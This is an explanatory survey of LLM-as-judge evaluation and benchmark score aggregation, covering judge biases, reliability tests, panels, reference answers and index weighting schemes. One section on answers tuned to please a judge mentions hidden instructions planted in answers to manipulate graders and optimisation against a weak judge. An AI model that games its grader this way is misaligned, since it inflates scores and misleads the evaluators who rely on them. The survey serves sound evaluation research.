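A judge may rank its own answers highly because they are good, so a test for self-preference has to take quality into account. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer made the bias about 8% smaller, so there is little to gain from hiding the names.

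This method can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own answers from a mistake it makes both when answering and when judging. If a model has learned something false about a drug, it will probably repeat the error in its answer and then miss it as the judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. The distinction helps explain the bias, but in both cases the judge's own model gets marks that another judge wouldn't give it.

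Judges may also favor their own outputs because they prefer familiar text, meaning text whose words they can easily predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that were equally familiar to the judge. Among the most familiar outputs, self-preference remained clear on programming tasks (1.48, where 1 means none) but almost disappeared on medical ones (1.03).

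A judge's bias towards its own answers can extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. This self-bias was about as large as a 0.02-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, enough to reverse a close ranking. The simplest remedy is to choose a judge whose developer has no model in the comparison.

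### Leniency

A lenient judge gives high marks to almost everything, which leaves little room to distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a request had failed, and gave 84–89% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. The study also checked whether a person who changed exactly the facts named in the explanation would then succeed. When comparing an explanation that passed this check with one that failed, the judges rated the passing one higher only 56–62% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

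When the researchers asked the judges directly whether those changes would work, the same figure rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna, 92% for Gemma-4-31B and 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. Some improvement was inevitable, since the new question matched what the study was checking, but the results show that at least two of the judges could recognise the bad explanations.

A judge can also notice an error but not penalise it enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge named the main mistake in a student's solution but still gave too many marks. In such cases, a stricter rubric would help more than a judge that is better at finding errors.

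Benchmarks can detect leniency by including answers whose correct mark is already known. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has its judges mark the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives good marks to either of the last two is too lenient.

### JudgeSense and the wording of the prompt

JudgeSense tests whether a judge's verdict changes when the instruction is reworded, for example from "Is this statement factually correct?" to a question about whether it is accurate. The revised benchmark has 880 items labelled by people, and Bellibatlu and colleagues used it to test 25 judges. They gave each judge every item in two wordings and ran each wording twice. They measured the effect of rewording as the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across the two wordings. Claude Haiku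 4.5 gave the same coherence score 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% when the wording changed, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better response | A or B | 4.5 points |
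| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

These averages exclude results where a judge gave the same verdict on identical prompts less than 90% of the time. Such a judge's agreement starts lower and has less room to fall when the wording changes, so its inconsistency can be mistaken for insensitivity to wording.

The coherence task offers five possible verdicts and the relevance task only two, so we can't conclude that coherence is five times as sensitive to wording as relevance. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five coherence scores into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points, still the largest of the four. Most changes on the full scale were by a single point. The judges were also poor at matching the experts' coherence scores. The best judge matched 45.2% of them, while giving every summary a 4 would have matched 34.8%.

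The loss on relevance may be too small to matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues set 2 points as the smallest meaningful loss, and the relevance result was not clearly above that threshold once they allowed for similarities between models from the same developer. No one outside the study checked that the paired instructions asked for the same thing. The study measures changes to individual verdicts, not to rankings. If a benchmark uses one prompt for every model, a wording that makes the judge stricter may lower all the scores by a similar amount.

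The first version of JudgeSense, which its author withdrew, described 75 invented items as coming from existing benchmarks and always put the correct answer first in pairwise questions. Soumik cites that version's finding that eight of nine judges always chose answer A, but those judges may simply have been choosing the correct answer.

Evaluators can reduce the effect of a prompt's wording by averaging marks over several versions of it. They can also replace a 1-to-5 rating with a yes/no question or a choice between two answers, if the benchmark doesn't need the finer scale.

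### The Judge Reliability Harness

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness tests a judge for several of these errors at once. It has a language model rewrite answers from a benchmark. The judge's mark should stay the same when a rewrite changes the layout, wording or length but keeps the meaning, and its verdict should change when a rewrite reverses the meaning. The harness also submits unchanged answers more than once.

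*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tests four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often their marks matched the expected mark on three benchmarks, averaged over the judges. On HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judges give a yes/no verdict on potentially harmful answers, and on PERSUADE they mark essays from 1 to 6.

| Change to the answer | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
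|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated unchanged) | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Layout (three kinds) | 50–62% | 73–83% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Meaning reversed | 63% | 50% | – |

The evidence is weak for Dev, Sloan and colleagues' conclusion that changes in layout disrupt judges more than changes in wording. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing disrupted judges more than layout changes did. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected mark on only 38% of unchanged essays, so the low figures for layout mostly reflect how hard it is to match the mark exactly. The study also used only ten original answers per benchmark, so one answer can move a judge's result by about 10 points.

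The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, uses records of AI agents carrying out tasks, with 16 records per test. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 here, missed 5 of the 16 records that the researchers had edited to break a rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 that followed the rules. Both judges were 81% accurate overall, but Opus was too lenient and Gemini too strict.

The harness is more useful as a tool than as a ranking of these four judges. A benchmark designer could run it on a few hundred of the benchmark's own answers and should compare each result with the result for unchanged answers.

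### Questions the judge can't answer itself

A judge without a reference answer can easily miss a mistake, such as the wrong valves in the heart-sound reply, if it can't answer the question correctly itself.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe this problem with a simple model. Suppose the judge works out its own answer to a question with *k* possible answers, gets it right with probability *c*, and accepts a response only if it matches. The judge accepts a correct response with probability *c*. It accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly. The chance that it scores a correct response above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

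½ × [1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)].

With five options and *c* = 0.2, the judge is guessing and the formula gives 0.5, no better than a coin flip. The result is worse if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is marking.

In their experiment, Claude Sonnet correctly answered 26.7% of research mathematics questions with five options. The formula gives a maximum of 0.54 for these questions, and the observed figure was 0.49. On factual questions without options, Claude Sonnet answered 56.7% correctly, the predicted maximum was 0.78, and the observed figure was 0.74. The formula's maximum is too low when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a judge can notice that an answer for a length has the wrong units without knowing the correct length.

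In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reference answer helps an LLM judge. They collected 1,200 responses to questions about mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and three people marked each one. They then compared each judge's marks with the human consensus, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it hadn't. Higher numbers in the table mean closer agreement with people.

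| Judge and its own answer | No reference | Reference written by the judge | Reference written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, incorrect | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, correct | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, incorrect | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

A human reference more than tripled agreement on the questions the judges had got wrong. A reference the judge wrote itself helped much less, since it usually contains the judge's own mistake. These judges date from 2024. Newer ones can answer more of the questions, but the same problem will arise on any benchmark hard enough to challenge the judge.

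The reference answer has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references they checked in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3.

References help most when a question has only one acceptable answer. On 500 pairs in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's accuracy, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally, from 64.5% to 91.9%. Part of this gain came from correct answers that repeated the reference and were therefore easy to match. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, the study found some evidence that a reference led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors. A rubric that allows for different good answers is safer for summaries.

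### Panels of judges

Some benchmarks average the marks of several judges or take a majority vote. GPBam uses three judges from three developers and takes the median mark, so one unusually harsh judge has little effect on the result. A panel also dilutes a single judge's preference for its own answers, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

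*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. They had to decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, three judges would be worth 1.7, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6.

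The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On two other datasets, it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best judge. The best judge is a demanding baseline, because an evaluator may not know in advance which judge that is. On the first dataset, the nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge chosen at random.

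Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but a benchmark that uses human opinion as its standard would still count them as wrong.

Judges from different developers still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family nor prompt style fully explained their shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked at 84 cases in which a cheaper kind of judge was confident but wrong. The median of three LLM judges gave the same wrong mark in 82 of them. In RAND's AgentHarm test, the best panel of three scored 90.6%, the same as GPT-4o alone. A second or third judge may be worth the cost, but after that the money is probably better spent on references or human marking.

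### Human spot checks

People can catch errors that a whole panel of LLM judges shares by marking a random sample of answers without seeing the judges' marks. The sample should include enough answers from each model to show whether the judges favour some models over others. If a judge marks one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, an average over all the models could hide both errors.

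Evaluators can also use spot checks to correct the scores statistically, but this saves only a limited amount of human work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is marking, the correction can at best halve the number of human marks an evaluation needs. This is a serious limitation for benchmarks of the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

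### Answers tuned to please a judge

Once developers know which judge a public leaderboard uses, they can learn what it rewards. They might train a model to use a format the judge scores highly, or test several versions and submit the one with the highest score. Some answers also contain text meant to manipulate the grader. Nagl cites a study in which 56.9% of attacks that hid instructions in answers succeeded against rubric-based graders.

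Developers can do this without meaning to cheat. Chen and colleagues used a judge to decide which changes to a model's instructions to keep. On research mathematics, where the judge was weak, the final version scored 23.8%, compared with 35.0% when they accepted changes at random. This shows how selecting for a judge's approval can make a model worse at the task, although they ran each method only twice.

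Tuning of this kind raises a model's leaderboard score without making its answers more useful, and it lowers the rank of models whose developers didn't do it. The judge's agreement with people may also fall over time, because the leaderboard's designers tested it on answers that hadn't been tuned to score well with it. The designers can make tuning harder by changing the judge without notice and keeping some questions private, but they also need to compare the judge's ratings with people's again on recent submissions, especially those near the top.

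## How the two sets of marks are combined

A mixed benchmark produces two sets of marks for each model. To combine them into one number, the designers put both sets on a common scale, give each set a weight, and take the weighted average. The scale can matter as much as the weights, because spreading one set of marks over a wider range increases its influence on the average.

### Points, percentages, standardised scores and ranks

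The simplest method is to add up the points the designers assigned to each question. This assumes that a point on an essay is worth the same as a point on a multiple-choice question. School exams work this way, and GAOKAO-Bench's 750-point total uses the point values from the Gaokao exam.

LLMEval-2 also adds up points, using a scheme given in *LLMEVAL-2 Chinese large Language Model evaluation II*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's documentation. A closed item is worth 5 points, 3 for the answer and 2 for the explanation. An open-ended item is worth 14, with 5 for accuracy and 3 each for informativeness, fluency and logic. In a subject with 28 closed and 12 open-ended items, the closed items total 140 points and the open-ended items total 168. The open-ended items are therefore 30% of the questions but about 55% of the points.

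According to the documentation, the total is the percentage of available points that a model earned in each subject, averaged over the 12 subjects. The published results fit this. Human graders gave GPT-4 an average of 4.048 out of 5 (81.0%) on closed items and 12.625 out of 14 (90.2%) on open-ended ones. A plain average of those percentages would be 85.6, but the published total is 86.72. Adding up points gives 86.0 if each subject has 28 closed and 12 open-ended items, and 86.7 if each has 25 and 15. For the typical model among the 20 tested, the published total implies that open-ended items were worth about 60% of the points, so most subjects probably had a few more than 12 of them.

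To make the two kinds of question count equally, a designer can convert each set of marks to a percentage and average the two. This assumes that 0% and 100% mean the same thing on both, which is often untrue because blind guessing earns marks on multiple-choice questions but almost none on an essay.

Standardising scores adjusts for differences in both average and spread. For each part, the designer subtracts the average of all the models' scores from each model's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. A standardised score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above average. The method assumes that a lead of one standard deviation is equally important on both parts. If the models are almost equal on the closed part, tiny and perhaps accidental differences there count as much as large differences on the open-ended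 part. Each model's standardised score also depends on which other models took the test.

Ranks keep only the order of the models. On LLMEval-2's closed items, GPT-4 led NewBing, Microsoft's search chatbot, by 5.4 percentage points, and Baichuan-13B-Chat led the next model by 0.1 points, but each lead counts as one rank.

The choice of method changes the order of four models that finished close together in 2023. The first three columns of numbers come from the marks that Zhang and colleagues published, and the others show the results of applying three methods to the same marks. Positions among the 20 models are in brackets.

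| Model | Closed | Open-ended | Published total | Average percentage | Average standardised score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xunfei-Xinghuo | 73.4% | 80.9% | 78.05 (3rd) | 77.14 (4th) | 0.96 (3rd) | 4.5 (joint 3rd) |
| Baichuan-13B-Chat | 68.6% | 83.4% | 77.51 (4th) | 76.01 (5th) | 0.86 (5th) | 4.5 (joint 3rd) |
| MiniMax-abab5 | 67.3% | 84.4% | 77.47 (5th) | 75.84 (6th) | 0.85 (6th) | 5.5 (6th) |
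| NewBing | 75.6% | 78.7% | 77.28 (6th) | 77.17 (3rd) | 0.92 (4th) | 5.0 (5th) |

NewBing came second on the closed items and eighth on the open-ended ones, so it does worse when the open-ended items count for more. None of these gaps is large enough to take seriously, so a model's exact position means little. Ranks are especially unreliable because they depend on which models are tested. If the researchers had tested only these four, each would have had an average rank of 2.5.

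One way to avoid the problem is to mark everything on the same scale from the start. The project's later benchmark, LLMEval-Fair, has only questions that call for a written answer, and GPT-4 Turbo marks each from 0 to 3, according to LLMEval's *Leaderboard*. The leaderboard also gives each model's score as a percentage of the best model's. For example, DeepSeek-R1's 91.23 becomes 97.40 because the leader has 93.67. This relative score falls whenever a new model beats the leader, even if the older model hasn't changed.

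### Converting Elo ratings

Pairwise grading produces wins, draws and losses instead of points. An *Elo rating*, a system devised for chess, turns them into a number. If models A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, A's expected score against B, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

Equal ratings give a predicted score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change them. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no maximum.

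In the original system, both players' ratings change after every match, so recent matches count for more. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 pairwise verdicts from LLMEval's first round and shuffled their order ten times. GPT-4's rank varied between first and third. They also estimated that if the judge were right 70% of the time, a model's rating would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 39 points, however many matches it had played.

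One suggested alternative to Elo is a simpler system that gives one point for a win and half a point for a draw. This works well when every model faces the same opponents, but otherwise it favours models that face weaker ones. Another alternative keeps Elo's scale but fits all the ratings at once, so the order of the matches doesn't affect them. Artificial Analysis does this with a method that also accounts for the judges' errors.

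Before averaging an Elo rating with percentages, the designer has to decide which ratings will count as 0 and 100. For AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses

(Elo − 500) / 2,000,

and treats anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. A lead of 400 Elo points is then worth 20 points out of 100, provided both ratings are between 500 and 2,500. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 40 points and the test would have twice as much influence on the differences between models within the new range. The divisor therefore works as a second weight, although it doesn't appear in the list of weights.

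### Nominal and effective weight

The *nominal weight* of a part is the share of the total that the designer assigns to it. Its *effective weight* is the share of the differences between models that comes from that part. Specialists in educational testing have long made this distinction, and *Nominal Weights* (Brennan, 2022) covers both kinds of weight along with the reliability of the total.

Suppose a benchmark gives its closed and open-ended parts equal weight, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' closed scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and their open-ended scores have one of 10, perhaps because all the models find the closed questions easy. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) The variance of the total, which is its standard deviation squared, is

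*s*ₜ² = *w*₁²*s*₁² + *w*₂²*s*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*cs*₁*s*₂,

where *w* is a part's nominal weight, *s* its standard deviation and *c* the correlation between the parts. The first two terms belong to one part each. The usual convention splits the last term, which they share, equally between them.

| | Own term | Half of the shared term | Sum | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.5² × 2² = 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 11% |
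| Open-ended | 0.5² × 10² = 25 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 89% |
| Total | 26 | 5 | 31 | 100% |

The open-ended part produces 89% of the variance in the total, even if the designer believes the two parts count equally. The total correlates at 0.99 with the open-ended scores and only 0.63 with the closed ones, so a reader could predict the ranking quite well from the open-ended scores alone.

Standardising both parts first would make their effective weights equal, as would keeping the percentages and giving the closed part five times the nominal weight of the open-ended part. Equal effective weights are not automatically better. If the models really are almost equally good at the closed questions, it seems reasonable that those questions contribute little to the differences in their combined scores.

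In LLMEval-2, by contrast, scores varied more on closed items than on open-ended ones. Across the 20 models, the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points on closed items and 5.8 on open-ended ones, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90. If the open-ended items held 60% of the points, their effective weight was about 54%. One reason open-ended scores varied less is that 3 of the 14 points on each item were for fluency, which barely distinguished the models. They all averaged between 2.57 and 2.90 on it.

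A test that all the leading models pass has almost no effective weight in comparisons between them. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, from its index because it no longer separated the best models. A less drastic remedy is to remove only the easy questions, as Artificial Analysis later did with CritPt v2, a physics test with 70 problems. It dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If two models both solve those 30, and one solves 20 of the remaining 40 while the other solves 12, the gap between them is 11 points on the full test and 20 points on the remaining 40 problems. The test's contribution to the gap in their total scores grows by the same proportion, even if its nominal weight stays the same.

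There is no standard way to choose the weights. *Choice of Weighting Scheme in Forming the Composite* (Chang, 2009) compares five schemes for exams, including equal weights and weights based on each part's reliability, standard deviation or measurement error. Designers can also fit the weights to an outside standard, as SuperCLUE's designers did with users' preferences. It seems best to base the weights on what the total will be used for. Someone choosing a model to draft letters has little reason to give half the weight to multiple-choice questions, even if a statistical method produces that weighting.

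### How reliable the total is

A part's effective weight also determines how much of its error reaches the total. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) distinguishes reliability in the broad sense from reliability coefficients, which are one way to express it. A coefficient of 0.9 means 90% of the variance in scores comes from stable differences between models and 10% from error.

If the errors in the two parts are unrelated, the reliability of the total is

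1 − [*w*₁²*s*₁²(1 − *r*₁) + *w*₂²*s*₂²(1 − *r*₂)] / *s*ₜ²,

where *r* is a part's reliability coefficient. Suppose that in the invented benchmark the closed part has a reliability of 0.9 and the open-ended part 0.6. The closed part contributes 0.5² × 2² × 0.1 = 0.1 to the error variance, and the open-ended part contributes 0.5² × 10² × 0.4 = 10. The total's reliability is 1 − 10.1/31, or about 0.67. Half of the nominal weight is on a very reliable part, but the total is only a little more reliable than the open-ended part alone.

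Other weights give quite different results for the same marks:

| Weighting | Effective weight of the open-ended part | Reliability of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on percentages | 89% | 0.67 |
| Equal weights on standardised scores | 50% | 0.83 |
| The most reliable weights (87% closed, 13% open-ended, on standardised scores) | 8% | 0.91 |
| Closed part only | 0% | 0.90 |

Psychologists and statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed. Lord and Woodbury (1955), in *The Most Reliable Composite Score*, derived formulas for dividing testing time between several tests and weighting their scores to make the total as reliable as possible. They specified in advance what the total was meant to measure, and that condition matters. In the invented benchmark, a designer who cared only about reliability would give the open-ended part almost no weight. But if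 the designer added essays to find out how well models write, a slightly more reliable total isn't worth having if it hardly reflects writing. Shifting some weight to the more reliable part may still be sensible, because a very noisy essay score doesn't reveal much about writing either.

The designer can also make the open-ended part more reliable by adding questions. Under the standard formula for lengthening a test, raising its reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 takes

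0.9 × (1 − 0.6) / [0.6 × (1 − 0.9)] = 6

times as many questions of similar quality. A subject with 12 open-ended items would need 72.

*Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores* (Wainer and Thissen, 1993) considered how to weight the two formats in human exams when the written section is less reliable and costs more to mark. Examiners can give the written section less weight, or they can add enough questions and marking to make it as reliable as the multiple-choice section, which is expensive and takes more of candidates' time. *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993) strengthened the case against the second option. It found that the written sections of American Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and history gave little information beyond what the multiple-choice sections already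 provided.

The trade-off is much less severe for language models, because a model doesn't get tired after 72 essays and an LLM judge can mark them cheaply. But extra questions don't remove a judge's systematic errors, and a consistent preference for one model's style will show up in the reliability coefficient as a stable difference between models.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

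The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely quoted score that combines closed and open-ended tasks. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each counting for 25%. The last column of the table gives the most similar test in version 4.1, from June, though not all are direct replacements.

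| Test | How it is marked | Weight | Most similar test in version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | LLM judges, with rubrics and pairwise choices; Elo | 15% | GDPval-AA v2, also Elo (20%) |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | LLM judge with a rubric | 5% | AA-LCR (6%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to existing software) | Automatic tests, plus an LLM judge with a rubric | 15% | SciCode (8%) |
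| AutomationBench (office software) | Automatic checks | 5% | τ³-Bench Banking (14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computing) | Automatic tests | 10% | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | Automatic tests | 15% | GPQA (6%) |
| CritPt v2, 40 hard problems (physics) | The test's own grading server | 10% | CritPt (6%) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual knowledge) | LLM compares answers with a key | 15% | AA-Omniscience (12%) |
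| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | LLM compares answers with a key | 10% | Humanity's Last Exam (12%) |

Tests with an answer key or automatic checks make up 65% of the index. Open-ended tests make up 20%, and FrontierCode, which mixes the two, makes up the remaining 15%. LLMs help to mark 60% of the index, including 25% where they only compare an answer with the key.

AA-Briefcase results go through the most steps before they count toward the index. LLM judges decide which of two submissions has the better analysis and which has the better presentation. They also mark each submission against yes/no criteria, and a program turns those marks into artificial matches between submissions. Artificial Analysis combines the three sets of matches into one Elo rating for each model, on a scale where GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has 1,000. The conversion formula turns a rating of 1,000 into 25 out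 of 100, which adds 3.75 points to the index. A model rated 100 points higher would be expected to score 64% against GPT-5.5 and would get 0.75 more index points.

When the company adds a model to the index, it freezes the Elo rating used in that model's total, so later matches don't change the total. Raschka (2026) points out that someone who recalculates a total from the published parts may get a slightly different answer, because the published Elo rating can keep changing.

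The weights also have little to do with the number of questions. Solving one more of the 40 CritPt problems in every attempt adds 0.25 points to the index, while one more correct answer among HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions adds 0.01. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, but both have a weight of 15%. This is sensible if a research task reveals more than a factual question, but luck on a few tasks can then move the index noticeably. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by running each CritPt problem five times and each Terminal-Bench-Science task three times.

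Some tests have scoring rules that widen the differences between models before the weights are applied. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks with about 13 criteria each, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Suppose one model meets each criterion 95% of the time and another 90%, with each criterion independent of the others. The first model would meet all 13 criteria in about 51% of attempts and the second in about 25%, so a 5-point difference on each criterion becomes a 26-point difference in their GDP.pdf scores. This rule suits a buyer who can't use a report with any mistakes, but for everyone else it gives GDP.pdf more influence than its 5% weight suggests.

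Between June and October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed or changed every test in version 4.1 of the index. It removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, GPQA and AA-LCR, and switched to new versions of Terminal-Bench, CritPt, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam. Pairwise Elo ratings fell from 20% of the index to 15%. FrontierCode and GDP.pdf, which are graded at least partly with rubrics, now make up another 20%.

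A score from one version therefore can't be compared with a score from another. Claude Opus 4.8's 56 on version 4.1 and Mistral Large 4's 26 on version 5.0 come from different tests with different weights. Changing only the graders can also change the scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded several of its grader models and one dataset, and reported slightly higher scores with mostly unchanged rankings. Raschka recommends noting the version and date of each score. On 2 November, 87 models in Raschka's gallery had a page on Artificial Analysis's site, but only 15 of them had a total on version 5.0, so comparisons with older models were often impossible.

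### Estimating one ability instead of averaging

A weighted average needs every model to take every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, avoids this by treating each benchmark score as evidence about a single underlying ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They predict a model's score on a benchmark with

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

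where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

In an invented example, two benchmarks have α = 3 and difficulties of 2 and 3. A model with an ability of 2.5 would score 82% on the first and 18% on the second. If one company published only the first result, and another company published only the second for an equally able model, the raw scores would make the first model look much more able. The formula assigns both models the same ability, which is possible only because other models have taken both benchmarks and their scores show how much harder the second one is.

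Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, reports that the public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 20-point gap between them sets the unit, but the zero is still arbitrary, so a model with 165 points can't be called 10% better than GPT-5.

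Some benchmarks count for more than others, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. A score is most informative about ability when it is near the middle of the curve, where a small change in ability changes the score a lot. A score near 0% or 100% shows little more than that the benchmark was too hard or too easy for the model, so a saturated benchmark loses its influence on the top models' estimated ability even if nobody removes it. The choice of benchmarks also matters. If half of them tested mathematics, mathematics would have a large influence on the estimated ability.

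The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't describe them fully, and chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained an average of 81% of the variation, so it works fairly well for the tests they used. But the formula sets the lowest possible score at 0%, although a model can usually score higher than that by guessing on multiple-choice tests. To use an Elo rating in the formula, someone must first convert it to a score between 0% and 100%, which brings back the problem of choosing the range.

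The two indices also differ in what they count as a model. Artificial Analysis lists different reasoning settings of the same model separately. According to *Frontier Lag*, Epoch AI's index takes a model's best result on each benchmark across all settings. Epoch AI's score is therefore closer to what a model can do with the best setting for each test than to what a user gets from one fixed setting.

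Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval with each score. In a table covering models released up to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points (interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2). The intervals overlap almost completely, so these scores are not a good reason to call either model more capable.

The same lead in points means something different on each index. *Frontier Lag* sets its threshold for a large capability gap at 12 points on Epoch AI's index. To check its results on other scales, it uses the gaps at the same percentile among the papers it examined, which were 5.0 points on the Artificial Analysis index and 94.7 points on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by Elo rating. This conversion holds only for that set of papers and models, because it matches percentiles rather than amounts of ability.

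## How grading errors change the total

A judge's errors on open-ended answers change the combined score less than they change the open-ended score, because closed answers make up the rest of the total. GAOKAO-Bench, for example, marked the same open-ended answers twice, first with teachers and then with an LLM judge, and published a total for each set of marks. The models it tested date from 2023 and are obsolete, but current mixed benchmarks still turn marks into totals in much the same way.

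### GAOKAO-Bench marked by teachers and by GPT-4-turbo

Zhang and colleagues gave the models exam questions without worked examples and told them to put their reasoning and their answer between set markers. They specified the format because they considered following instructions as important as knowledge. A program marked the objective answers by pattern matching, and the researchers averaged the two teachers' marks for each subjective answer.

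To calculate a model's total, the share of marks it earned on each kind of question in each subject is multiplied by the points that kind carries in the real exam, and the results are added up. Science and humanities candidates all take Chinese, English and mathematics, though their mathematics papers differ. Science candidates also take physics, chemistry and biology, while humanities candidates take politics, history and geography. Open-ended questions carry 419 of the 750 points in the sciences and 400 in the humanities. In the sciences, GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, earned 220.6 points on closed-answer questions and 213.6 on open-ended ones, which rounds to its published total of 434.

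In a later revision of the paper, GPT-4-turbo graded the same open-ended answers. It received the question, the standard answer, a worked analysis, and marking criteria in which teachers had split the answer into scoring points.

| Model | Sciences, teachers | Sciences, judge | Change | Humanities, teachers | Humanities, judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 447 | 440 | −7 | 485 | 535 | +50 |
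| GPT-4-0613 | 434 | 428 | −6 | 480 | 523 | +43 |
| ERNIE-Bot | 333 | 348 | +15 | 397 | 436 | +39 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 300 | 314 | +14 | 368 | 408 | +40 |
| ERNIE-Bot-turbo | 274 | 262 | −12 | 306 | 328 | +22 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as less than 2% of the total in the sciences and around 5% in the humanities. The marks for closed questions are the same in both totals, so all of the difference comes from the open-ended questions. GPT-4-0613's extra 43 points are 6% of the whole humanities exam but 11% of the points the judge could award. The same judge would have caused a larger percentage error in the total on a benchmark with fewer closed questions.

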